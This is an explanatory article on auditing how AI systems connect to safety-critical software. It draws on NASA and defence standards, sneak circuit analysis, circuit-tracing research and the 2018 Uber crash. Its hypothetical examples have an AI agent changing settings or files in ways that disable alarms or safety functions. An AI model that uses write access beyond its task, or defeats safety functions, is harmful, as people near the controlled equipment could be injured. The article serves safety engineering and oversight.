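# Auditing the interfaces between AI systems and safety-critical software

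## What an interface audit examines

An interface audit checks the connections between an AI system and the software that keeps a physical system safe, such as a chemical reactor, a car's brakes or an aircraft's flight controls. For each connection, the auditor establishes what the AI system can change on the other side and what limits those changes, and asks for recorded evidence of both. Most of the method comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for hazards in a design and reduces them before anyone gets hurt.

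A model that only displays a forecast can mislead the person who reads it. If the same model has a login, a network address or a place in a control loop, its output can move a valve without a person intervening, or change a file that another program reads a week later. That output may pass through programs that nobody considered part of the safety system.

### Safety-critical software and what connects to it

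NASA's *SWE-205*, an entry in the space agency's software engineering handbook, classes software as safety-critical if it meets at least one of five criteria. The software

- causes a hazardous condition or event, or contributes to one;
- controls or mitigates a hazardous condition or event;
- controls safety-critical functions;
- reduces the damage once a hazardous event has happened;
- detects that the system may be entering a hazardous state, reports it and takes corrective action.

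A program can therefore be safety-critical without being a source of danger. Software that shuts off a boiler's burner when the pressure climbs is safety-critical, even though the worst it can do on its own is fail to act. NASA has its assurance staff confirm that hazard reports cover "action, inaction, or incorrect action" by software. They also recheck the list of safety-critical software at each project review, because it may become clear that a program controls a hazard only after the design has matured. Connecting an AI system is another good reason to recheck the list. NASA's checklist includes whether software processes or displays data that people use for safety-critical decisions, so a model that only summarises sensor readings for a control room may itself belong on the list.

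A safety function is one thing that safety-critical software does to prevent harm, such as closing a valve when pressure is too high. One program may perform several, and the auditor lists each separately because an AI system may be able to reach one but not another.

A learned component is a part of a system whose decision logic comes from training on data rather than from a person, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians. According to SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), two bodies that write aviation standards, current certification relies on designs that people made for other people to explain and audit, with source code traceable to functional requirements. A neural network also has source code, but it only does arithmetic on numbers that training produced. NASA calls for tests that exercise 100% of safety-critical code, and for a cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number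 of independent routes through a piece of code) of 15 or lower, or else a risk assessment explaining the exception. A network could meet both figures with a few short loops of multiplication and addition, but an auditor still wouldn't know when it would make a car brake.

An interface is any point where one component's output, or lack of output, can change what another component does. Network messages and shared files are the obvious cases. NASA's catalogue of software hazard causes includes others that a wiring diagram would hardly show, such as memory shared by two programs, an overloaded communication bus, and a task that fails to release a resource another task needs.

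### Three forms of write access

Write access is the ability to change another component's data, settings, code, commands or operating state. It comes in three forms.

Direct write access is the ability to send a command that another component carries out, as when a voice assistant unlocks a front door. People think of this form of access first, and it is the easiest to find because the command and its effect appear close together in the logs.

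Indirect write access means being able to change code, settings or data that another component uses later. Suppose a household asks an assistant to tidy up the heating schedule, and the assistant lowers the frost-protection temperature from five degrees to zero. Nothing happens until the first freezing night in January, when the pipes freeze and the log shows that the heating controller followed its settings. NASA treats such material as part of the safety case, and its staff must confirm that someone has tested the values of any loaded data, rules and scripts that affect hazardous behaviour.

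Inhibiting write access is access that can be used to switch off or delay a safety function. Delay is included because a brake command that arrives two seconds late may be no more useful than one that never arrives. Someone who silences a smoke alarm while frying fish has switched off a safety function. The house looks normal and is no more likely to burn, but the alarm won't sound if a fire starts that evening. NASA's checklist covers several such cases, including stored command sequences that remove more than one barrier against a hazard, and software that lets operators disable safety controls unintentionally.

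The forms overlap. For example, raising the temperature at which an alarm sounds changes a setting and also switches the alarm off for part of its range, so an auditor can enter it under both headings.

A write path is a chain of one or more interfaces through which a change made by an AI system can reach safety-critical software. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by calling software tools) might have no direct access to a pump controller but still be able to edit a spreadsheet from which a nightly script loads the controller's settings. The inventory of AI systems, safety functions and write paths has to include that chain. Auditors can look for such chains by drawing components as points and interfaces as arrows between them.

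### Grading software by how much it controls

Some write paths deserve far more work than others. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) has a scheme for deciding how much each one deserves.

Engineers assess hardware risk by combining the severity of an accident with its probability. The standard does not rely on this method for software, on the ground that most software serves one application, so there is no failure history for estimating a failure rate. A fault tree is a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident. According to a briefing from a US National Defense Industrial Association conference, engineers drawing one therefore typically make the conservative assumption that the probability of a software failure is 1 when they have no analysis to justify a lower figure.

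The standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over hazardous hardware, which it divides into five categories. It combines the category with one of four levels of severity to give the software criticality index, a number from 1 to 5. A catastrophic accident could involve death, permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more. A critical one could leave someone with a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. A less serious accident is marginal if it causes lost working days and negligible otherwise.

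| Control category | What the software does | Index if catastrophic | If critical | If marginal | If negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, with no planned way to detect an error and step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act; or shows information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
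| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and neither supplies nor carries safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

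A lower index requires more work. Index 4 requires safety-specific testing. Index 3 requires that testing to be in-depth and adds analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. The index sets the minimum work a programme must do before anyone can assess the risk, and the Department of Defense states explicitly that it is not a measure of the risk itself. A manager who does not complete the index 1 work must record the software's contribution as a high risk, then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting that risk.

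For example, a model might read the temperature and pressure in a chemical reactor and estimate how much coolant the reactor needs. A runaway reaction could kill people, so the severity is catastrophic at every stage. At first the model only displays its estimate, and a separate relief system would prevent an explosion whatever the operator did. The model is therefore in category 4, with an index of 3. Next the plant lets the model prepare the valve command, which takes effect when the operator presses a button, and each known way of overheating has its own independent safeguards. This puts the model in category 3, with an index of 2, so engineers must now analyse the design as well. Finally the plant removes the button and the model sends the command itself. The model is then in category 2 if the relief system has time to act and category 1 if it doesn't. The index is 1 in both cases, so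 engineers must also analyse the code.

The required work increased twice because the interface changed, even though the model's weights and accuracy stayed the same.

The standard can also place an "advisory" display in category 2, the same category as software that moves the valve itself. This happens if the operator must act at once on what the screen shows and a wrong or late display would let the accident happen. A confirmation button also gives less protection than it seems to. The Department of the Air Force (2026), in a safety rule for its Arnold test centre, puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications at between 0.001 and 0.1. Under the rule, engineers may not rate an accident as less likely than level C, the third-highest of the standard's probability levels, if a human action is one of the main safeguards.

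Index 1 causes a difficulty for a learned component, which has no code that sets out its decisions, and MIL-STD-882E does not resolve it. A speaker at a 2023 NDIA conference noted that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reported that the only change since 2012 added requirements on harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a revision F would follow only if the responsible working group recommended one and the Defense Standardization Council approved it. No revision F appears to have come out by October 2026, so there is no revised text on AI to apply. A standards catalogue lists the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) as the current version,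 and the Air Force rule, dated 1 May 2026, still builds on it.

The 2012 text covers the most common way AI is introduced, which is by connecting it to software already in service. Under it, programmes should regrade older functions when they join a larger set of systems, and should examine their functional and physical interfaces. For example, if engineers graded a pump controller years ago on the assumption that only the control room could command it, the controller needs a new grade as soon as an AI agent gets a login.

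### Freedom from interference

An auditor hopes to find freedom from interference between a learned component and a safety function. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines this as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" where such failures could violate a safety requirement. TASKING's *Freedom from Interference* (2021) notes that an element is a system or any part of one, hardware or software. A failure cascades when one element's failure causes another element of the same item to fail. An item is the system or group of systems that implements a function of the vehicle. For example, if a fault in the music player can overwrite memory that the brake controller uses, the two are not free from interference.

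A separate passage of the standard, which exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* quotes, gives interference a direction. The failure runs from a part with a low safety rating, or none, into a part with a higher one. That is the direction an interface audit cares about most, since a learned component will often be the part with the weaker rating. (exida warns that freedom from interference is nevertheless not simply the lack of interference in this narrower sense.)

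In *A question about ISO26262*, a post to a system safety mailing list, the engineer Haworth (2017) wondered whether the definition's wording was exactly what its drafters intended. For AI systems, the literal wording is too narrow. It requires something to fail first, but a learned component can send a disastrous command in the correct format when nothing is broken. ISO (2018) states that the part of the standard on safety analyses does not address nominal performance, that is, how well a system does its job when it is working as built. The definition also covers only elements of the same item, which would exclude an agent on a distant server that can change a vehicle's settings. An auditor does better to broaden the definition to require that no output of the AI system, faulty or not, be able to defeat the safety function.

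### The three questions of an audit

An audit of any interface comes down to three questions:

1. Is every write path known?
2. Is each write path limited?
3. What evidence shows that the limit holds?

They have to come in that order, because a strict limit on one path achieves little if a second path bypasses it. Here, a limit is something outside the AI system that refuses or caps a change. In the reactor, the valve controller might reject any command that takes the coolant flow below a fixed minimum. An instruction telling the model never to send such a command is weaker, because it relies on the component that the limit is meant to restrain. NASA counts an unbiased, documented fact as objective evidence if it shows that someone performed or confirmed an activity. A dated log of engineers sending the forbidden command and the controller refusing it would qualify, unlike a supplier's assurance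 that the controller would refuse it.

Developers of AI systems more often offer an accuracy score as evidence. Suppose the reactor model gives the right coolant setting in 99.9% of test cases, and does equally well in the plant. At one command a minute, it sends 1,440 a day, of which one or two are wrong. The auditor cannot learn from the score which equipment a wrong command can reach, or how far the valve will move when one arrives. The score is also no evidence that the controller's minimum works, because the test compared the model's outputs with correct answers and never sent the controller anything. Raising the score to 99.99% would usefully make wrong commands rarer, but it would not narrow the model's access.

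SERC's *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report* (2026), from a US research centre for systems engineering, argues that testers must go beyond static performance metrics and deliberately look for conditions that disprove a safety assumption. At an interface, the assumption is usually easy to write down ("coolant flow never falls below the minimum"), and engineers can test it without waiting for the model to make a mistake. They replace the model with a test program that sends the worst value the interface will carry at the worst moment, and record what the coolant valve does.

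## Sneak circuit analysis, and what is missing when a component is learned

The quality of an inventory of write paths depends on the search used to compile it. In the 1960s, engineers in the US space programme developed a systematic search for electrical circuits whose connections can cause an accident even when every part works. The launch of Mercury-Redstone 1 was an accident of this kind.

### The four-inch flight

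On 21 November 1960 NASA tried to launch an uncrewed Mercury capsule on a Redstone rocket. The engine lit and shut down almost at once. The rocket rose four or five inches and settled back on its fins. The escape tower, a small rocket meant to pull the capsule clear in an emergency, then took off without the capsule and climbed to 4,000 feet. Three seconds later the capsule began to release its parachutes on the launch pad.

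NASA's *MR-1*, an extract from the agency's history of Project Mercury, reprints the explanation engineers reached two days later. A plug in the rocket's tail connected it to ground equipment and pulled out once the rocket had risen about an inch. The plug had two prongs, and by design one came out about half an inch of travel before the other. Current could close a relay that signaled a normal engine cutoff if one prong was out, the other was still in, and the rocket had no other connection to electrical ground. On this launch the second prong came out 21 milliseconds after the first, which was apparently just long enough for the relay to close.

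The prongs therefore separated in the planned order, but the interval between them was longer than in earlier Redstone launches. Ordinary Redstone missiles were lighter than the Mercury version, so they left the pad faster. The engineers reasoned that the relay had never had time to close in those launches. Time magazine, which gave the interval as 20 milliseconds, reported NASA spokesmen as saying that this was the first such event in 60 Redstone firings.

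The capsule also worked as built. It received the normal cutoff signal, which would have come about 140 seconds into a full flight, and ran the sequence for a normal cutoff. The signal was the same whether the engine had completed its burn or had barely started. Checks before launch could not have revealed the fault, because the relay caused it only when the rocket had no ground connection, and a rocket being tested on the pad always had one.

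The explanation was still a hypothesis when the engineers wrote it down. Staff at Cape Canaveral had proposed it, and their colleagues in Huntsville had yet to test it on another rocket. The repairs fit it, though. NASA added a ground cable long enough to stay connected until every plug had pulled out, which removed the unintended route. It also changed the rocket's circuits so that a cutoff signal could reach the capsule only after 130 seconds of thrust, which limited what a false signal could do to the capsule, whatever its cause.

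### From wiring data to network trees

NASA began a formal search for such faults on the Apollo spacecraft in early 1968. Its contractor, Boeing, set out the method in the *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970). Boeing defines a sneak circuit as a path with a hidden electrical condition that "causes an unwanted function or inhibits a wanted function". The condition is present when the system leaves the factory and can take effect without a component failing.

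Analysts start by collecting detailed schematics, cable diagrams, lists of which wire joins which pin, and operating manuals. Boeing warns against relying on summary drawings, since whoever drew them may have left out wires that matter. Analysts also need a way to learn of every design change, because changing the wiring invalidates earlier analysis of the circuit.

They then redraw the circuits as network trees, with power sources at the top, ground at the bottom, and only the switches, loads, diodes and junctions in between. A circuit that filled many pages of drawings now fits on one sheet. Analysts first draw every switch as closed in every position, so that the tree contains all conceivable current paths, and only afterwards rule out combinations that the hardware makes impossible. They also draw any plug that separates in normal operation as a switch. A network tree would therefore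 show that the Redstone's tail plug can open, even though it would look like a fixed connection on an ordinary schematic.

Next the analysts look for standard patterns in each tree. NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995) lists five: a single line from power to ground, a "power dome" where several supplies meet, a "ground dome" where a line splits towards several grounds, a combination of the two domes, and an H, in which a crossbar connects two lines from power to ground. The H is the most suspect because current can flow through the crossbar in either direction, depending on which switches are open. NASA attributes almost half of critical sneak circuits to it.

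Boeing's first example, which NASA supplied, is an H. It does not name a rocket, but the failure is very close to that of Mercury-Redstone 1:

```
  "engine on" command           abort switch
  (through plug 2)             (abort / safe)
          |                          |
    engine-on coil                   |
          |                          |
         N1 ---- engine-off coil --- N2
          |
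  ground (through plug 1)
```

In an abort, the switch feeds current in at N2, and it flows leftwards through the engine-off coil to ground. In the safe position, the switch connects N2 to a safety ground so that a stray voltage cannot trigger an abort. If plug 1 pulls out while plug 2 still supplies current, the engine-on current loses its route to ground at N1. It then flows rightwards through the engine-off coil to the safety ground at N2, and the engine stops.

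Finally, the analysts work through a list of clues for each pattern. A clue is a question based on past failures, such as whether current can reverse in a branch or whether two supplies at different voltages can end up connected. According to NASA's guideline, the H pattern has more than 60 clues.

*Sneak Circuit Analysis for the Common Man* (Miller, 1989) gives an aircraft example in which the normal cargo-door switch takes its power from the landing-gear circuit, so that the door opens only when the gear is down. A separate emergency switch opens the door in flight. If a crew member closes the emergency switch while the normal switch is also closed, current runs backwards through the normal switch into the gear circuit and lowers the landing gear. A diode, which passes current in only one direction, prevents this. Each switch works as intended when the other is open, so an engineer testing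 them one at a time would pass both.

### Four kinds of sneak condition

Boeing sorts sneak conditions into four kinds. The examples below are Boeing's, except for the car radio, which comes from the US Naval Sea Systems Command's 1980 manual, *Contracting and Management Guide for Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA)*.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Current, energy or program logic takes an unexpected route | With the ignition off, the radio switched on, the hazard lights on and the brake pedal down, a car's radio comes on in time with the flashing brake lights |
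| Timing | Something happens, or fails to happen, at an unexpected moment | Two independent controls send a motor opposite commands, and its switch cycles without stopping |
| Indication | A display is false or ambiguous | One lamp lights when either of two valves closes, so the crew cannot tell whether both have |
| Label | A wrong or vague label leads an operator to give the wrong input | A circuit breaker's label names one load, although the breaker can power everything in its tree |

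Labels belong in a list of electrical faults because Boeing counts the operator's observations and actions as part of the circuit. An operator who believes a misleading lamp can complete a dangerous path by acting on it. The same reasoning applies to an agent, which chooses among its software tools largely by their names and descriptions. If a tool called "refresh settings" also restarts a pump controller, an agent can stop the pump while doing exactly what its user asked.

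Analysts extended the method to software by examining control flow, the order in which a program carries out its instructions. They had noticed that programs with known sneak paths tended to have certain shapes in their flow diagrams. They adapted their path-searching programs for wiring to accept program logic, and drew up new clues. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command guide, the search finds faults such as loops with no proper exit, unreachable code, and unused ways into a subroutine. The British Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, in *Sneak Circuit Analysis*, classifies software sneaks separately as sneak outputs, sneak inhibits, sneak timing and sneak messages. A sneak inhibit, where program logic blocks a wanted function, is the closest match to inhibiting write access.

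Engineers can also analyse hardware and software together. In 1980 the Navy guide described this as a fairly new procedure that few contractors offered. AIAA's *Performance-Based Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA) Requirements* (2009), an American aerospace standard, covers hardware, software, operator actions and combinations of them. An interface audit needs the same scope because a write path may run from a program through a person to a relay.

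### What it costs and what it misses

The Navy guide lists the price of analyzing software as about $10 per assembly instruction in 1979 dollars (assembly is the language closest to what a processor executes), so a program of 10,000 instructions cost around $100,000. Analyzing hardware cost $29 for a resistor, $79 for a relay, and $468 for a large integrated circuit, and a sample system of 1,000 mixed parts came to $103,800. Miller adds that a typical job produced hundreds of network trees, and that contractors kept many of their clue lists and much of their software private.

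Because the analysis is expensive, NASA recommends it only where the potential for a hazard is high. This is sensible, but it means someone has to decide which parts are critical before the analysis can reveal any unexpected links to them. According to the Navy guide, any narrowing of the scope makes the analysis less effective. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore start at a safety function and trace backwards through whatever can affect it, rather than stop at the edge of a subsystem marked as critical.

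Boeing reports finding more than 60 sneak circuits on Apollo after two years, along with many errors in the drawings. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1993) reports 44 on Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s. Boeing also says that changes to the crew's procedures could prevent most of the Apollo ones. That is cheaper than rewiring a spacecraft, but it leaves the path in place and relies on astronauts to remember not to use it.

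Neither total indicates how many sneak circuits remained. The Navy guide is frank about this: it is "virtually impossible" to determine whether an analysis has found all or nearly all of them. It also describes several blind spots:

- The analysis assumes that every component works, so it does not replace a study of component failures.
- It covers only what is on the drawings. Stray capacitance, an electrical coupling between nearby conductors, can make an amplifier oscillate, but no draughtsman draws it and the analysis would normally miss it.
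- A person has to judge each suspicious pattern, and people make mistakes.

Another limit of sneak circuit analysis is that it searches only for unintended paths, so it misses paths that the designers intended but that are still dangerous. Control-structure analysis, which examines who commands what and with what feedback, is better suited to finding those.

### Why weights are not a logic diagram

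A complete and accurate drawing is not enough for sneak circuit analysis to work on a neural network. An auditor who has the network's layout and its weights, the numbers set by training, already has the equivalent of such a drawing, because together they determine everything the network computes. Boeing's analysts had to track down missing spacecraft drawings and wonder whether technicians had followed them.

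Sneak circuit analysis breaks down even on a small neural network, such as one with 10 inputs, three layers of 100 units each, and 2 outputs. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, then passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. The network has 21,200 connection weights, which is tiny by current standards, but a signal can get from any one input to any one output by 100 × 100 × 100 routes, or one million. There are 20 pairs of inputs and outputs, so the network has 20 million routes in all.

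Sneak circuit analysis depends on most of those routes being absent. In a wiring harness, nearly all pairs of points have no wire between them, so a path from the cargo door to the landing gear is surprising. In the example network, everything has a path to everything else, so finding one gives the auditor no information. Every network with that layout also has the same pattern of connections, so an analyst would draw the same tree for a network that stops a vehicle for pedestrians and one that ignores them.

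They differ in the sizes of the weights, which a tree leaves out. An analyst could try deleting all the small weights. Sometimes the network still works quite well afterward, but this isn't guaranteed, because a hundred contributions of 0.01 add up to as much as one contribution of 1.

The switches are also a problem. Each unit in the example acts rather like a switch, since it passes on either a value or zero. With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations of settings, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Boeing's analysts could rule out a combination because a switch lever cannot be in two positions at once. Ruling one out in the network means showing that no input produces it, which is a hard mathematical problem. For some small networks, solvers can settle such questions and prove a limit on the output. A large language model is harder still, because its attention mechanism lets each word draw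 on earlier ones in proportions that depend on the text, so part of the wiring in effect changes with every prompt.

Even with unlimited computing power, an analyst would have to know what a circuit is for before calling a path a sneak. The relay in the Redstone had the stated function of signalling a normal cutoff, so everyone could agree that it should not close four inches above the pad. Training adjusted the weights of unit 57 in the second layer because doing so improved the network's final answers, and nobody wrote down what the unit should or should not respond to. The auditor can compare the network's outputs with a requirement, but has no requirements for anything inside it. There is also no established list of clues, because compiling one would take a history of accidents traced to recognisable patterns of weights.

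### Circuit tracing as audit evidence

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. If they could label the parts reliably, an auditor would have something like a schematic. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two papers on a method that is fairly close in spirit to a network tree. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

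A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers do not label units. Instead, they train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's main processing layers, using a much larger set of elements called features. Training pushes this network to use only a few features at a time, which makes many of them easier to interpret. A researcher can then label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

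The researchers then choose one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to the others and to the model's next word. They remove the weak contributions and group related features to get a diagram of manageable size, called an attribution graph. In one example, the answer to the prompt is the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from there to "Austin". To check this route, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas in the original model with activity for California, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

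That check is an experiment on the model itself and could have failed, so an attribution graph is better evidence than the model's own account of its reasoning, which may be wrong. But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves. The figure dates from early 2025, and better tools may well have raised it since.

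A higher share would still not let an auditor show that a given output never occurs, which is the claim an auditor most wants to support. The claim that an agent never sends the command to open a drain valve, for example, covers every possible input, but each graph explains only one prompt. Even if the researchers had found all their graphs satisfying, the auditor could not be certain what the agent would do on the next prompt.

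Another problem is that the graphs mainly show active features, whereas a claim that something never happens depends on whatever prevents it. In a graph of a harmless answer, the feature that would have produced the valve command is absent, and the auditor cannot see how close it came to switching on. The method also takes the model's attention over the prompt as given, so it does not explain that part of the computation. Whatever the second network fails to reproduce goes into the graph as unexplained error, and the route to a forbidden command could run through that error.

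For a language model, the literal claim is usually false anyway. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token, and therefore every sequence of tokens, has some probability, including the valve command. Rounding or a rule that discards unlikely tokens can make this probability exactly zero for a particular prompt. Without such a cut-off, analysis of the model alone can establish at most that the command is very improbable.

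*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) proposes a thesis about the whole model rather than single prompts. The thesis is that the representations a model can put into words form a global workspace, which in psychological theory is a shared store whose contents are available to many separate processes at once. If this is right, an auditor would have a good place to look for whatever a model is working on, such as a plan to open the valve. But a claim of "never" also has to cover anything that affects the output without passing through the workspace, and not finding a plan on the prompts examined does not rule it out on others.

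Both lines of work are more useful for disproving a safety claim than for proving one. A single trace from an innocent maintenance request to the valve command is enough to refute a claim that this never happens, and an auditor can confirm the trace by running the request. Traces can also suggest which inputs to test next or help explain an incident afterwards. Sneak circuit analysis has the same limitation, according to the Navy guide, but its analysts could at least list and check every path on the drawing. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical processes. The guidance leaves open whether explanation tools are adequate for that setting.

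### Drawing the network as one box

Sneak circuit analysis still works on the conventional software around the network. The Navy guide describes a system-level version in which the analyst treats each subassembly as a simple source or load and studies only the connections between them. This version assumes that every subassembly generates its outputs correctly, and the guide recommends it mostly for equipment that engineers already understand well. Because that assumption does not hold for a learned component, an auditor can keep the same drawing but treat the network as one box whose outputs may take any value the interface can carry, at any moment, or fail to arrive.

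The rest of Boeing's procedure then carries over with little change. The auditor collects the permissions and settings in force, not the ones in the design document. The auditor draws every permission as though someone were using it, just as analysts drew every switch closed, and removes it only when there is evidence that a combination is impossible. Shared resources deserve the attention that analysts gave to the H pattern. In the reactor, the coolant model might save its flow setting in a file that also holds the temperature at which the alarm sounds. If the model's account can rewrite the whole file, the model has a path to the alarm, even though the valve controller and the alarm are both working properly.

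This treatment is pessimistic. It will flag routes the model would never use, and someone will have to spend time closing them, but the auditor doesn't need to predict what the network will do. NASA's 130-second lockout worked on the same principle. It kept an early cutoff signal from reaching the capsule even if the engineers had misunderstood where the signal came from. It could not have kept the Redstone's engine running; the longer ground cable was meant to do that.

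## An interface that disabled emergency braking: the Uber test car of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 with factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it was switched off whenever Uber's automated driving system was in control. Uber and Volvo both knew this and had engineering reasons for it. Sneak circuit analysis is designed to find unintended paths, so it would probably not have flagged this deliberate one.

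The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determined that the probable cause of the crash was the inattention of the operator. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. For an interface audit, it is more useful to examine why neither of the car's two automatic braking systems stopped it.

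### The timeline in seconds

Uber's system detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". The label determined the goal the system assigned it. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the system treated it as stationary.

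The system predicted an object's path from the object's goal and earlier positions. But whenever the object's label changed, the system discarded those positions and treated the object as new. Calculating a speed takes at least two positions, so each change of label left the system unable to detect that Herzberg was moving.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence, based on data the car recorded:

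| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system calculated or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects her; label "vehicle", not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects her; label "other", stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Label "vehicle", stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Still "vehicle", now travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Label alternates several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
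| 2.6 | 44.6 | Label "bicycle", stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Still "bicycle", travelling along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Label "other", stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Label "bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system starts a plan to slow gradually |
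| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system never labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian. Even the right label might not have been enough to predict her path, because Uber had not included crossing away from a crosswalk among the goals the system could assign to a pedestrian. The system could predict such a crossing only if it tracked someone continuously as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block.

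Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, above 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 60 feet during that second.

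After the delay, the system could brake up to its limits only if doing so would prevent the collision. If it was too late for that, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

The limit on jerk mattered as well as the delay. At 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up to the permitted maximum of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that braking immediately, under the same limits, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to somewhere between 30 and 35 mph. Under the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have been a little over 20 mph.

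An auditor could have found all of this without looking inside a neural network. The perception system produced the unstable labels, but people had decided to discard the earlier positions, wait one second and limit the braking.

### Why Volvo's emergency braking was off

Volvo's system, sold as City Safety, warned the driver of a likely collision and then braked if the driver did nothing. It was active when a person drove the car. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo gave Uber access to its driver-assistance systems so that they would switch off automatically when Uber's system took over.

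The companies gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so either system was likely to misread the other's signals. Also, Volvo had not designed the brake module to give either system priority if both sent commands.

The Los Angeles Times (2018), reporting on the board's preliminary findings, wrote that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That fits the final report's explanation of the limits on Uber's own braking, but it doesn't explain why Volvo's system was off. An auditor who relied only on that explanation would have looked for a false-alarm problem and missed the conflict in the brake module.

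Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The system braked 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These favourable results come from the manufacturer, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was meant to work for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

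The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety without fully replacing its function. Uber's system limited braking to 0.71 g, although police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road.

### What a list of commands would have missed

While driving, Uber's system could steer, accelerate, brake and sound an alert. An auditor could ask what harm each of these commands might do. Braking too hard could cause a rear-end collision, for example, and steering the wrong way could put the car on the pavement. The resulting list would look complete, but it would omit the disabling of Volvo's emergency braking.

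That happened when the operator engaged Uber's system by pulling up a red knob on the centre console and pressing a silver button behind it. The change of mode alone stopped a safety function from working, without a separate command or a decision by a neural network, so it is a case of inhibiting write access.

An auditor who worked backwards from the safety function would have been more likely to find the problem, because they would have asked which component brakes hard for a pedestrian in each driving mode. In autonomous mode, Uber's system did so within limits, and the operator was responsible for the rest. The auditor could have confirmed this on a closed track by engaging Uber's system and moving a dummy into the car's path.

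### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in the way the parts of a system control one another. Like sneak circuit analysis, it accounts for accidents in which every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of an anti-theft device that disabled rental cars if they moved while the engine was off. Car ferries in Washington state moved the cars with their engines off, so people could not drive them ashore.

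The method's basic unit is a control loop. As Thomas (2018) describes it, a controller sends control actions to a process and may get feedback from it. The controller has a process model, which is its current picture of the process, and an algorithm that uses the model to choose the next action. A controller can be a person, a program or a whole department. Thomas (2013) notes that accidents often occur because the process model is wrong. In Tempe, the process model contained a bicycle travelling along the next lane, but a woman was walking across that lane.

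The analyst needs to know what a controller can command and what feedback it gets, but not how it reaches its decisions. This makes the method suitable for a learned component. It has four steps:

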